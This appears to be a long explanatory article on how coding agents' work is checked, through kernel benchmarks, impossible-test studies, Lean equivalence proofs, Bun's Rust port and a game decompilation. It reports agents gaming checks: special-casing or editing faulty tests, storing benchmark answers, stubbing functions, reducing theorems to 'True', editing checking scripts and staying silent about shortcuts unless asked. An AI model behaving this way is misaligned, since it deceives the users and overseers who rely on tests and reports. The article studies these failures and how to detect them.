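At least two of the four hacks could be classified differently. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that multiplied a table of predictions by the wrong entries of a list, because it used the row number instead of the column number. This looks like an ordinary indexing mistake, and it barely changed the answer because the problem asked only for an average over about a billion random values. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for running products that stops once the product reaches zero and leaves the remaining outputs at zero. The result is correct unless a later value is infinite or undefined,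 since zero times any ordinary number is zero. The shortcut saves time because the product reaches zero within about 150 of 32,768 steps on the test inputs, but many programmers would call it a fair optimisation with an edge case.

Three other problems had an answer of zero for every input, because their operations cancelled out. GPT-5.5 detected this and wrote kernels that returned zeros, for speedups of up to 235x. The kernels were correct, so no test could reasonably have rejected them. Zhang and colleagues removed the problems because a high score on them doesn't measure skill at writing kernels.

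### How many accepted kernels are wrong

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested nine kernels with planted faults and 15 correct ones to find out what the usual check misses. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed input size. One of them worked on rows of 256 numbers but failed on rows of three because it mishandled leftover space at the end of a row. Varying the sizes and comparing the results with a high-precision reference exposed all nine and rejected none of the correct kernels. Because Sarkar chose the faults, the experiment can't show how often models make them.

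A check's error tolerance can also let wrong code pass. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that a kernel returning only zeros could pass four of the first 60 KernelBench problems. One of the four is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so a typical share is about 0.0000025. The check allows an absolute error of 0.01 in the BF16 format, so zero passes.

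Two incorrect kernels passed the check this way in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283, which they investigated because no processor could move the data that fast. The other applied softmax to pieces of each row instead of the whole row, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.74 was believable, and for two days they thought it was their best result. They propose checks that measure the error relative to the size of the correct output, count how much of the output the kernel wrote, and test known properties, such as whether each row adds up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

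The largest audit of this kind, reported in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), covered 2,638 kernels from a public collection of training data. Shah and Shrestha treated a kernel as accepted if the collection recorded a speedup for it, then applied several checks that need no tolerance. For example, a kernel should give identical output when run twice on the same input, and it should not reuse the memory that holds an earlier result. If the input contains an infinity or a NaN (the marker for an undefined result such as 0/0), the output should have infinities and NaNs in the same places as the reference.

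In all, 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, failed at least one of these checks, and no choice of tolerance would have let them pass. But 868 of them failed the check for infinities and NaNs, and without that check the failure rate drops to 8.7%. A kernel that turns a NaN into an ordinary number can hide a problem from someone training a large model, who may rely on NaNs to detect failed calculations, but users whose data never contains infinities or NaNs would not notice any difference.

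Shah and Shrestha's full set of checks, including some with tolerances, rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's standard test accepted, while the reverse happened for only 14. The researchers traced 31 of the disputed cases by hand. Sixteen were plainly broken, eight depended on the tolerance and seven fell outside the scope of the audit. One of the broken kernels multiplied matrices 4.04 times as fast as the reference but stored every result in the same piece of memory, so a second call overwrote the answer from the first.

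Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, considered more broadly what a user needs from a kernel. They audited six existing verifiers on 716 kernels, including some they had constructed as controls. Of the kernels that a verifier accepted and the audit could classify, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the verifier.

Most of those failures were kernels that passed the main calculation to an existing library, although Li and colleagues' rules required the model to write that part itself. Comparing outputs can't detect this, because the library gives the right answer. The rules were stricter than the original ones, since the prompts behind the two largest collections had not banned library calls in general. On those two collections, the audit found evidence of wrong output in only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels, which is the more relevant figure for a user who only wants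 a fast and correct program.

### Shortcuts in agent loops

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent stacks, each a combination of model and harness, on speeding up 12 deliberately slow C programs, typically about 15,000 lines long. The agents worked in a full loop, in which they could profile, edit and time the code. Hidden tests checked the final output.

A few of the first results were too good to be credible, with recorded speedups that included 108x, 110x and 493x. Cui and colleagues read the records of these runs and identified seven shortcuts. In four, the program produced the expected answers without doing the work. Two skipped part of the required behaviour, and one swapped in a different compiled file. GPT-5.5 produced six of the seven shortcuts, and Kimi K2.6 produced the other.

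In one case, the agent studied how the benchmark exercised the program, worked out the structure of the data, and rewrote the source code to suit it, without touching the final tests. One of the rules that Cui and colleagues later added suggests what such code can look like. It forbids a dictionary from calculating a value from its key instead of returning the value that the program stored. If a benchmark fills the dictionary using a simple formula, the dictionary can answer every lookup in the benchmark by applying that formula to the key, without storing anything.

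An agent that takes a shortcut may still be able to speed up the code without it. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 used the same shortcut on a program that solves systems of equations. When Cui and colleagues re-evaluated the task under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 in Codex reached a genuine speedup of 13.1, while Kimi K2.6 reached only 1.0.

Cui and colleagues found it hard to say where specialisation became exploitation, because developers often profile a program on real data and tune it for what they see, and the agents did something similar with the benchmark's data. The researchers therefore asked whether the same idea would still help on equivalent data. The dictionary fails that test, and so do the stored answers in PerfAgent's timing loop. But a company that runs a program on the same dataset every night may be happy with code that suits only that dataset, so benchmark designers have to state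 in advance whether such speedups count.

The audit probably missed some shortcuts, because it concentrated on suspicious results and one expert judged them. A shortcut with a modest speedup could have gone unnoticed, as the faulty softmax kernel did for two days.

Among the remaining results, no combination of model and harness came first on more than four of the 12 tasks. The choice of harness could make a large difference on a single task. Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times as fast in OpenCode but only 1.04 times as fast in Claude Code. Each combination ran only once per task, so gaps like this could partly be luck.

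Cui and colleagues also ran a small relay experiment. When an agent stopped, it summarized what it had tried, what had worked and why it had stopped. A new session, sometimes with a different model and harness, continued from the edited code and the summary. The second session improved on the first in all eight attempts, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. The experiment covered only two tasks and did not compare the relay with a longer first session or with a restart without the summary, so the extra time alone might explain the gains.

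### How often agents exploit a faulty test

Counting shortcuts on ordinary tasks is difficult because somebody has to judge each one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this judging by making tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and altered the tests. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The researchers instructed the agent to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions.

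GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The 54% result is more convincing evidence of exploitation than the 76%, even though it is lower. When a single test disagrees with a long bug report, an agent might believe that the test reflects what the developers want. That explanation is less plausible when two tests contradict each other.

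Even so, some passes were less serious violations than others. In one conflicting task, a test requires an error message to mention one name, and an added test requires it to mention another. A message with both names would satisfy both tests. Other agents went further. Some edited the tests, which was the Claude models' usual method. Some made a function count its calls and give a different answer each time. Some returned an object that compared as equal to anything the test compared it with.

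In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes came from one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. Each time, the agent had added code that handled the faulty test separately. These rates don't show whether models have improved since 2025, because Ghosh gave the models tools and up to three submissions per task, while Zhong and colleagues' models had no tools on LiveCodeBench and up to ten submissions. Ghosh also didn't use the SWE-bench tasks, on which the older models had done worst.

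In 16 of 55 cases in Ghosh's records, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. The number of failed test runs beforehand also didn't predict which agents would exploit the test. These findings don't support the idea that agents turn to shortcuts only after honest attempts fail. The agents apparently read the test file, noticed the odd line and wrote code for it.

When Ghosh requested a final report after each session, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases, though they had mostly written no messages at all. A harness that checks only the exit status would record a success, but a user who asks for such a report could correct the test.

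### Remedies and what they cost

Ghosh found that adding one sentence to the prompt could greatly reduce how often Sonnet 5.5 exploited faulty tests. On 60 one-off tasks, the model exploited the faulty test 22 times with neither sentence added, six times when told that a person would review the work, and once when told not to write special cases for tests. Neither sentence measurably lowered its success on the normal versions of the tasks.

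Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies on the older models:

| Remedy | Effect on impossible tasks | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks | It fell only from 66% to 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks |
| Tests that the agent can read but not edit | Passes fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Agents could still write special cases |
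| Hidden tests | Passes fell almost to zero | Agents solved fewer of the normal tasks |
| An option to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks | Little effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and slightly fewer normal tasks solved |
| One submission instead of up to ten | The average fell from 38% to 33% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks | Success on normal tasks fell from 83% to 80% |

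Hiding tests has the biggest drawback because it removes the feedback that makes an agent loop useful. A team can get some of the benefit by showing the agent most of the tests and keeping a few hidden for a final check. The hidden tests lose their value if the agent learns their results and can try again. Reporting a faulty task takes the agent little effort, but a person then has to read the reports and repair the tests.

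For kernels, testing more values on the same sizes takes little computing time and doesn't reject kernels legitimately specialised for those sizes. Zhang and colleagues' four versions are public, though, and a model could learn to expect them. Varying the sizes, as Sarkar did, catches other faults but also rejects kernels built for one known size, so the user has to specify which sizes matter. Another method is to leave the test inputs out of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this for the four kernels they had classified as hacks, the new versions no longer contained the shortcuts. But without the sizes, a model can't tune a kernel for them, and much of a good kernel's speed comes from that tuning.

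Stricter verifiers also reject good code. Li and colleagues used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks. It approved a kernel for only 62 (27%). Human reviewers judged 60 of these clean and one unsafe, and did not review the other. The six existing verifiers approved kernels for 40% to 90% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of the kernels they chose were unsafe. When someone can prove that two programs are equivalent, they avoid having to choose test inputs. But most teams will have to decide how many unsolved tasks they can accept in exchange for fewer unsafe kernels.

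A language model can also review the agent's work for signs of exploitation. In Ghosh's study, a reviewing model caught all 55 special cases and wrongly flagged five of 202 legitimate solutions, but the special cases were short and undisguised. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, older reviewing models had detection rates of 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a patch can touch many files and a shortcut is easier to mistake for a repair.

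## Proofs of equivalence in place of tests

A test suite checks only the inputs somebody chose. An equivalence proof is a mathematical argument that a new function returns the same result as an old one for every input. A proof checker is a program that accepts such an argument only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how an agent found the proof, so the checker can accept a proof even from an agent that is often wrong.

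In the mailing example, the fast version uses a set to check for repeats, while the old one scans the ordered list of kept addresses. To prove the two versions equivalent, an agent has to show that the set and the list always hold the same addresses. Both start empty, and each step adds an address to both or to neither, so by induction they match for input lists of every length. The version that shuffled the addresses can't be proved equivalent, because its output differs on some lists.

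### The old program as the specification

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, used this kind of check for making code faster, partly because audits of graphics kernels had found so much wrong code that passed tests. Their agent works in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It receives a function f and has to produce a faster function f′ together with a proof that the two are equal:

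minimise t(f′), subject to a machine-checked proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x

Here t is the running time on a fixed workload. A fast function without a proof gets no credit, even if it is correct, so the check can reject good code. The agent also can't tell from a failed proof whether the code is wrong or the argument is incomplete.

Proofs about programs usually need a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Specifications are hard to write, and if one leaves out behavior that users rely on, an agent can remove that behavior. Using the old function as the specification avoids this problem because it already gives an answer for every input. The specification doesn't have to be fast, so programmers can keep the simplest version they trust and let an agent search for a fast one.

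A proof also makes it safer to show the agent the workload, because the agent can't prove that a program with stored answers equals the original. The agent can still specialise the code for that workload. If a faster method works only on sorted lists, for example, the new function can check whether the list is sorted and call the old code if it isn't. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut would have needed a similar check for negative numbers.

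### Replacing recursion with a table

One function in the study finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising numbers you can get by deleting some numbers from a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, 4, that series is 1, 2, 4, so the function returns 3.

The original function goes through the list and tries both taking and skipping each number that could extend the series. If the whole list is increasing, every number can extend the series, so each one doubles the number of branches, and a list of 30 numbers produces more than a billion.

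The agent's version works backwards and fills a table with the length of the longest series that starts at each number. In the example, 4 gets a 1. The number 2 gets a 2 because 4 can follow it, and 3 also gets a 2. The number 1 gets a 3 because 2 and 4 can follow it. The largest entry is the answer. For 30 numbers this takes fewer than 500 look-ups, and on the study's inputs it ran about 4,468 times as fast as the original.

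The proof is harder than the code because the two versions keep track of different things. The original remembers which number it took last, while the table has one entry per position and no record of earlier choices. The agent therefore proved a more general statement: for any remaining list and any last number taken, the largest table entry among the numbers that could come next equals the original's answer. The induction goes as follows:

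1. For an empty list, both versions give zero.
2. Assume that the statement holds for some list, whatever the last number taken was, and put a new number x in front of it.
3. If x is too small to extend the series, both versions skip it, and the assumption gives the result.
4. If x can extend the series, both versions compare the best series that takes x with the best one that skips it. Each option depends only on the shorter list, where the assumption already makes the two versions equal.

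Taking x makes it the new last number, so step 4 needs the assumption for a different last number from the one it started with. A proof that covered only the program's starting point, where it has taken nothing yet, could not complete that step.

### Large gains in functions, small gains in applications

Ye and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol 189 short functions from Verina, a Lean benchmark. Codex produced faster proved versions of 156, including 21 that needed a second try. The median speedup was only 1.12, counting the functions without an improvement as 1. A few very large gains raised the geometric mean to 1.85. The three largest, up to 128,292-fold, came from using a formula instead of a loop to add up numbers. The gain was 25% or less in 85 of the 156 cases, and some of the smallest gains may be timing noise despite the repeated measurements.

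Few real applications exist in Lean, so the researchers built Aqueduct, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into it. In 17 translated applications, the agent chose which functions to improve and produced 92 rewrites that were proved equivalent to the Lean functions they replaced. All 92 ran faster than those functions, with a median speedup of 1.40x and a geometric mean of 1.86x. One rewrite, much like the mailing example, replaced repeated filtering of a list with a single pass and a set. When two items had the same title, the old function kept the last one, and the agent had to prove that the new function did too.

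The applications themselves gained less. The rewrites sped up 47 of 51 usage scenarios, by an average factor of 1.12. By Amdahl's law, making part of a program 1.86 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.12 if that part takes about 23% of the running time. The agent had picked its targets by reading the source and tracing which functions call which. Ye and colleagues propose testing whether profiles would help it pick better ones.

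### What the proof leaves out

The proofs show that the optimised Lean code is equivalent to the translated Lean code, but only tests connect the translation to the original program. A proved rewrite therefore keeps any mistake that the translation introduced. Across 40 applications, the translations passed 87.7% of the 18,642 hidden tests that the originals passed. For the file archiver 7zip, the figure was 62.7%.

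Requiring a proof of equivalence also preserves any mistakes in the old program. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the company Harmonic had proved 23 of Verina's reference programs incorrect. A function equivalent to one of those programs is also incorrect.

The proofs don't cover reading files or using the network, because Lean doesn't define what these operations do. Users also have to trust the compiler that turns the proved code into a running program.

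The proofs don't cover speed, so the researchers still had to measure it on particular workloads. Moving to Lean slowed the applications far more than the rewrites sped them up. The optimised applications were faster than the originals in three of the 51 scenarios and took about seven times as long on average. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can prove their optimisations correct than that users should switch to the optimised applications.

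Requiring proofs without a timing requirement can lead agents to write slow code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write Lean programs and prove that they met written specifications. One task was to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference solution used an efficient but intricate algorithm of 409 lines. Agents using three model configurations instead submitted programs that try every assignment, because these are much easier to prove correct. With 20 workers, such a program would have to try about 2.4 quintillion assignments.

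Agents can also cheat. While developing the benchmark, Ye, Lou and colleagues found a submission for a route-finding task that proved one function correct but told Lean to run a different one. The second function gave the right output on all 20,440 generated graphs, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the swap. Both studies now forbid such substitutions, check each proof in a fresh copy of the project, and reject proofs that rest on assumptions the agent added.

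### Proving an optimisation once or checking each result

A compiler applies the same optimisation to many programs, so its developers can prove once that the optimisation preserves the behaviour of every program it might receive. Alternatively, they can use credible compilation, in which the optimisation produces a certificate each time it runs. The certificate is a set of facts that relate the new program to the old one, and a checker confirms that these facts make the two programs equivalent. If it can't, the compiler discards the change. With this method, developers only have to prove the checker correct.

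In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 build three optimisations, once with credible compilation and once with verification. The first removes code that can never run. The second also removes assignments whose values the program never reads, and the third replaces variables with constants.

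| Work | Agent's active time (hours:minutes) | Tokens generated (millions) | Lines of proof added | Supervisor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, with certificates | 0:18 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code, proved once | 5:58 | 12.3 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Unread assignments, with certificates | 1:05 | 1.9 | 0 | 7 |
| Unread assignments, proved once | 8:11 | 16.4 | 8,158 | 37 |
| Constants, with certificates | 1:10 | 1.8 | 0 | 15 |
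| Constants, proved once | 9:40 | 17.9 | 6,131 | 59 |
| Updates to the certificate checker | 3:55 | 7.0 | 791 | 24 |

Proving took 8 to 20 times as much of the agent's time as using certificates. The ratio falls to about four if the time spent updating the checker is counted towards certificates. The checker needed updates partly because it had rejected some correct certificates, for example when an instruction jumped to itself. The compiler already had a proved checker when the experiment began, so a team starting without one would save less time.

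The need for a proof also changed what the agent built. It repeatedly narrowed the optimisations to make them easier to prove. At one point it handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment, until Rinard told it to cover the rest. It also chose slow algorithms, and its first proved version of the constants optimisation was too slow to use on larger programs.

Even after improvements, the proved version took almost ten times as long as the certificate version, including certificate checking, on the benchmark program that was slowest to compile. The proved version was faster on the smallest programs, because checking took up nearly all of the certificate version's time. Rinard suggests using certificates while an optimisation is still changing and proving it once the design has settled.

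A compiler can combine the two methods. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and a team of agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, into Lean in about six weeks. The step that assigns variables to processor registers has no proof of its own, but a proved checker examines its output every time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours improving the compiler while keeping the overall proof valid. On 29 small programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert. The same model achieved only a 2.3% reduction when it worked on the original, which uses an older proof system. Each figure comes from a single attempt, and the Lean version already differed slightly from the original before the model began.

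### When the specification is wrong

New behaviour has no old program to match, so a proof about it needs a written specification. The proof checker confirms only that the code meets that specification. If the specification wrongly started the library's late fines on the third day, an agent could still prove that $1.60 is the right fine for a book ten days late.

Such mistakes are common even in benchmarks that people wrote with care. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks. They judged 80 of the reference specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. One specification for an encryption task shifts the letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decryption. Another picks the smallest prime where the task asks for the largest. In several others, missing brackets turned a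 requirement into one that almost any program meets.

A proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 proved programs correct on 34 of the 81 tasks with a faulty specification or supporting definition. It did so most often when the fault made the specification too weak, because a weaker requirement is easier to satisfy. The agents found more faults when they wrote their own specification from the task description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference.

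Agents can make similar mistakes when they write the statements themselves. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave agents Python programs and asked for Lean versions with theorems about their behaviour. Lean's type checker accepted every file from Codex and Claude Code, but a language model that compared the agents' theorems with the intended ones gave average scores of at most 0.105 out of 1. In the CompCert project, the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove, even though the project had built without errors.

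Failed proofs can help expose a bad specification if agents are also allowed to try to prove that no program could meet it. Ye, Lou and colleagues found 38 faulty specifications in nine of their 43 projects using this method and proofs that reference programs violated their specifications. One of these specifications required a function to accept the character "=", while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". The researchers repaired all 38, but their first repair of four was also wrong, and a second agent caught the error.

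## Which coding tasks can be checked automatically

Programmers can easily define the right result when a new program has to behave like an old one. They struggle when the request is to make code easier to maintain. Four conditions largely determine how well an automatic check can work:

- People agree on what a right answer is.
- The check is fast, cheap and repeatable.
- The check gives feedback on partial progress. If the number of failing tests drops from 900 to 800, the agent can tell that its edits are helping.
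- The check rarely accepts wrong work.

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Solving a sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, for example, but checking a finished one is quick. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A Chinese commentary on the essay, *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* by the blogger NOTA6 (2026), lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: an objective answer, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, a result that closely reflects the answer's real quality, and a score that can rank answers.

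OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well, because it determines how much a model can practise. To practise, the model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one.

Both accounts are mainly about training. In an agent loop, the model is already trained, and it may not have learned to do a task even if the task is easy to check. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks models do best on whatever AI companies choose to include in training. He expects AI to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

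The table gives rough grades to eleven kinds of task. Each grade assumes a good check of the kind available for that task, so a port of a program with few tests would not count as strong.

| Task | Agreed right answer? | Fast, repeatable check? | Feedback on partial progress? | What the check can miss | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: porting a program that has a test suite | Yes, the old behaviour | Yes | Yes, the number of failing tests | Behaviour without a test | Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript |
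| Strong: reproducing a reference program | Yes, the reference | Yes | Yes, function by function | Very little if the match is exact | A 2009 shooting game |
| Strong: fixing a bug that has a failing test | Usually | Yes | Little | Fixes that suit only the test | SWE-bench issues |
| Strong: speeding up fixed behaviour | Yes, the old output | Yes, with repeated timings | Yes, the running time | Errors on untested inputs, unless there is a proof | Accelerate Bench programs |
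| Partial: interfaces | For functions, less so for looks | Slower, since it needs a browser | Yes, items on a checklist | Ugly or confusing pages | Web pages written by Qwen models |
| Partial: security | For crashes, but not for every attack | Yes, for crashes | Little | Attacks that nobody tried | Bun's parsers |
| Partial: distributed systems | Usually | Slow, and results vary | Yes, response times | Faults that depend on rare timing | A hotel booking system |
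| Weak: maintainability | Reviewers differ | Only for formatting and similar rules | Some | Code that is hard to change | Patches to the JavaScript library stdlib |
| Weak: design | Rarely | No | Little | Needless complexity | The same game's settings |
| Weak: unclear requirements | Not until the user reacts | No | Yes, the user's corrections | A program that nobody wanted | Engineers' chats with a coding assistant |
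| Weak: choosing a research direction | Not until the results are in | No, it can take years | Little | Good work on the wrong question | A new scientific hypothesis |

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and kept finding crashes and leaks caused by freeing memory too early, twice or never. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

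The team moved to Rust partly to get a better check on how code handles memory. Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes before the program runs, while a style guide would have needed reviewers to enforce it.

The team also had to check that the new program still behaved like the old one. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the team could run them on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions, each of which checks one result.

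Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the old structure. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

At first the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. Once Bun compiled and its basic commands ran, the agents worked through the failing tests. The first full run had failures in 972 test files. Two days later, 23 files still had failures, and a day and a half after that, every test passed on Linux.

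The compiler alone would have been a poor check. When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner merged the port 11 days after it began. By then every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he had checked that no tests had been skipped. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

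The tests produced at least one false rejection. A test required Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 nested tables, which the old parser could not handle. The new parser used less memory per level of nesting and could read the file, so the test failed.

They also missed faults. By July 2026 the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's `assert` always runs the code inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs that code in the version developers use for debugging, but not in the version users get. One of these calls also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked for developers but broke for some users. An agent also left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

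Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only those that somebody noticed. Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed".

The port was meant to reduce memory faults, but matching the old behaviour could not show that it had, so the team needed other measurements. In one, Bun packaged the same project 2,000 times in a single run. The old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609, although part of this reduction came from fixing leaks after the port.

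### A game that looked 80% finished

In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) also had a program to copy, but for the first month his agents could not automatically compare their work with it. He and a few collaborators wanted to decompile a game, or reconstruct its source code from the compiled program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009).

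Three agents reconstructed functions and a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read.

The code was also wrong in many places. The agents misidentified types and the layout of data in memory, invented logic, and removed logic they considered unnecessary. They also made design changes nobody wanted. The original game read its settings directly from memory, but the new version looked each one up in a hash table, which was orders of magnitude slower.

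The reviewer had access to the original game but no definition of "correct". Heumann had also asked for modern, portable code, so a difference from the original could be a bug or an improvement. When a worker wrote a comment justifying a difference, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking the original.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a similar first impression in a much smaller test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote text-only copies of the games Balatro and Slay the Spire that were mostly playable. Some of their faults showed up only on close examination or would probably take an experienced player to notice.

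Heumann's team then added an exact check. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), they compiled each reconstructed function with the original compiler and compared the result with the game byte by byte. Memory addresses can differ harmlessly, so for those the check tested only whether each reference led to the same item.

Some agents tried to get around the check by copying the original processor instructions into the new source code as inline assembly, which produces the right bytes without reconstructing any C++. Others edited the checking script to exclude their functions. The team moved the checks to its continuous integration system and protected the script against changes.

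After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly, according to Tom's Hardware. The 16% that were present but didn't match aren't necessarily wrong, because two pieces of code can do the same thing and still compile to different bytes. The improvement can't be attributed to the check alone, because the team had also added more agents and nobody has reported how many functions would have matched after the first month.

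An exact-match check also lets an agent work by trial and error. Lewis found in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that agents would try dozens of variations to improve a match, although they struggled with simple arithmetic on memory positions.

Code that passes a weak check, such as compiling, can still be wrong. CodeReport Global cites an April 2026 study of decompilation in which 99% to 100% of the reconstructed code compiled, but only 32% to 42% passed when the researchers ran it. Giving the model feedback from running the code raised the pass rate to between 43% and 50%.

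### Interfaces, security and distributed systems

A program can check some interface requirements, such as whether a button opens a menu. Others, such as whether a page looks good, depend on taste.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) turned both kinds into checklists averaging 26 items, about 38% of which concerned functions. A language model scored each web page from its source code and screenshots. Its ranking of eight models that write web pages was close to the human ranking, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge may be good enough to compare models over hundreds of tasks, but a coding agent has to choose between individual pages.

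Screenshots also can't show what happens when a user clicks something. During training, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The Qwen Team therefore had a second system click, scroll and fill in forms in a real browser, and the judge scored the recordings. Code length stayed stable under this judge. When the team used it to select training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

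Some security failures are easier to detect automatically than others. Since the port, the Bun team has run a fuzzer on its parsers around the clock, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that lets a user read somebody else's files may run normally. A tester has to think of that attack before a tool can try it, so the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review.

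Distributed systems often have a clear right answer, such as one booking per hotel room, but a fault may appear only when two messages arrive in an unusual order. A test can pass a thousand times without ever producing that order. Speed is easier to measure, but the team also has to know what speed to expect. Zhang, Guan and colleagues, who tested agents on the hotel booking system, knew how fast the healthy system was because they had added the faults themselves. A company with a slow system usually doesn't have that figure.

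### Patches that pass tests but aren't ready to merge

In August 2025, METR compared test results with reviewers' judgments of the same agent's work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from stdlib and hypothesis, two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Reviewers examined 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

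Only four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do what the issue asked. METR estimated that the four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue, so even patches that passed left about a third of the work to do.

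The sample was tiny, the model is now old, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers. METR addressed some of these problems in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

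Maintainers don't always agree on good human work, so METR also had them review human-written patches and adjusted the results for this disagreement. After the adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still about half their benchmark score. METR also found signs that agents' work, as judged by maintainers, was improving more slowly than their test scores, though daily.dev describes this finding as weaker.

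These figures aren't an upper limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and none could respond to a review, as a human contributor would. A loop could also have caught some of the faults with ordinary checks, such as a linter to find bad formatting and more tests to find patches that break other code, which was one of the maintainers' reasons for rejection.

Rejections for poor code quality are harder to automate. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by copying the same 30 lines into four files. Every test passes, and the problem appears months later, when somebody changes those lines and misses one copy. A tool can count repeated lines, but sometimes two similar pieces of code should stay separate because they will later change in different ways. Deciding whether to combine them requires knowing how the project is likely to develop.

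### Unclear requirements and research directions

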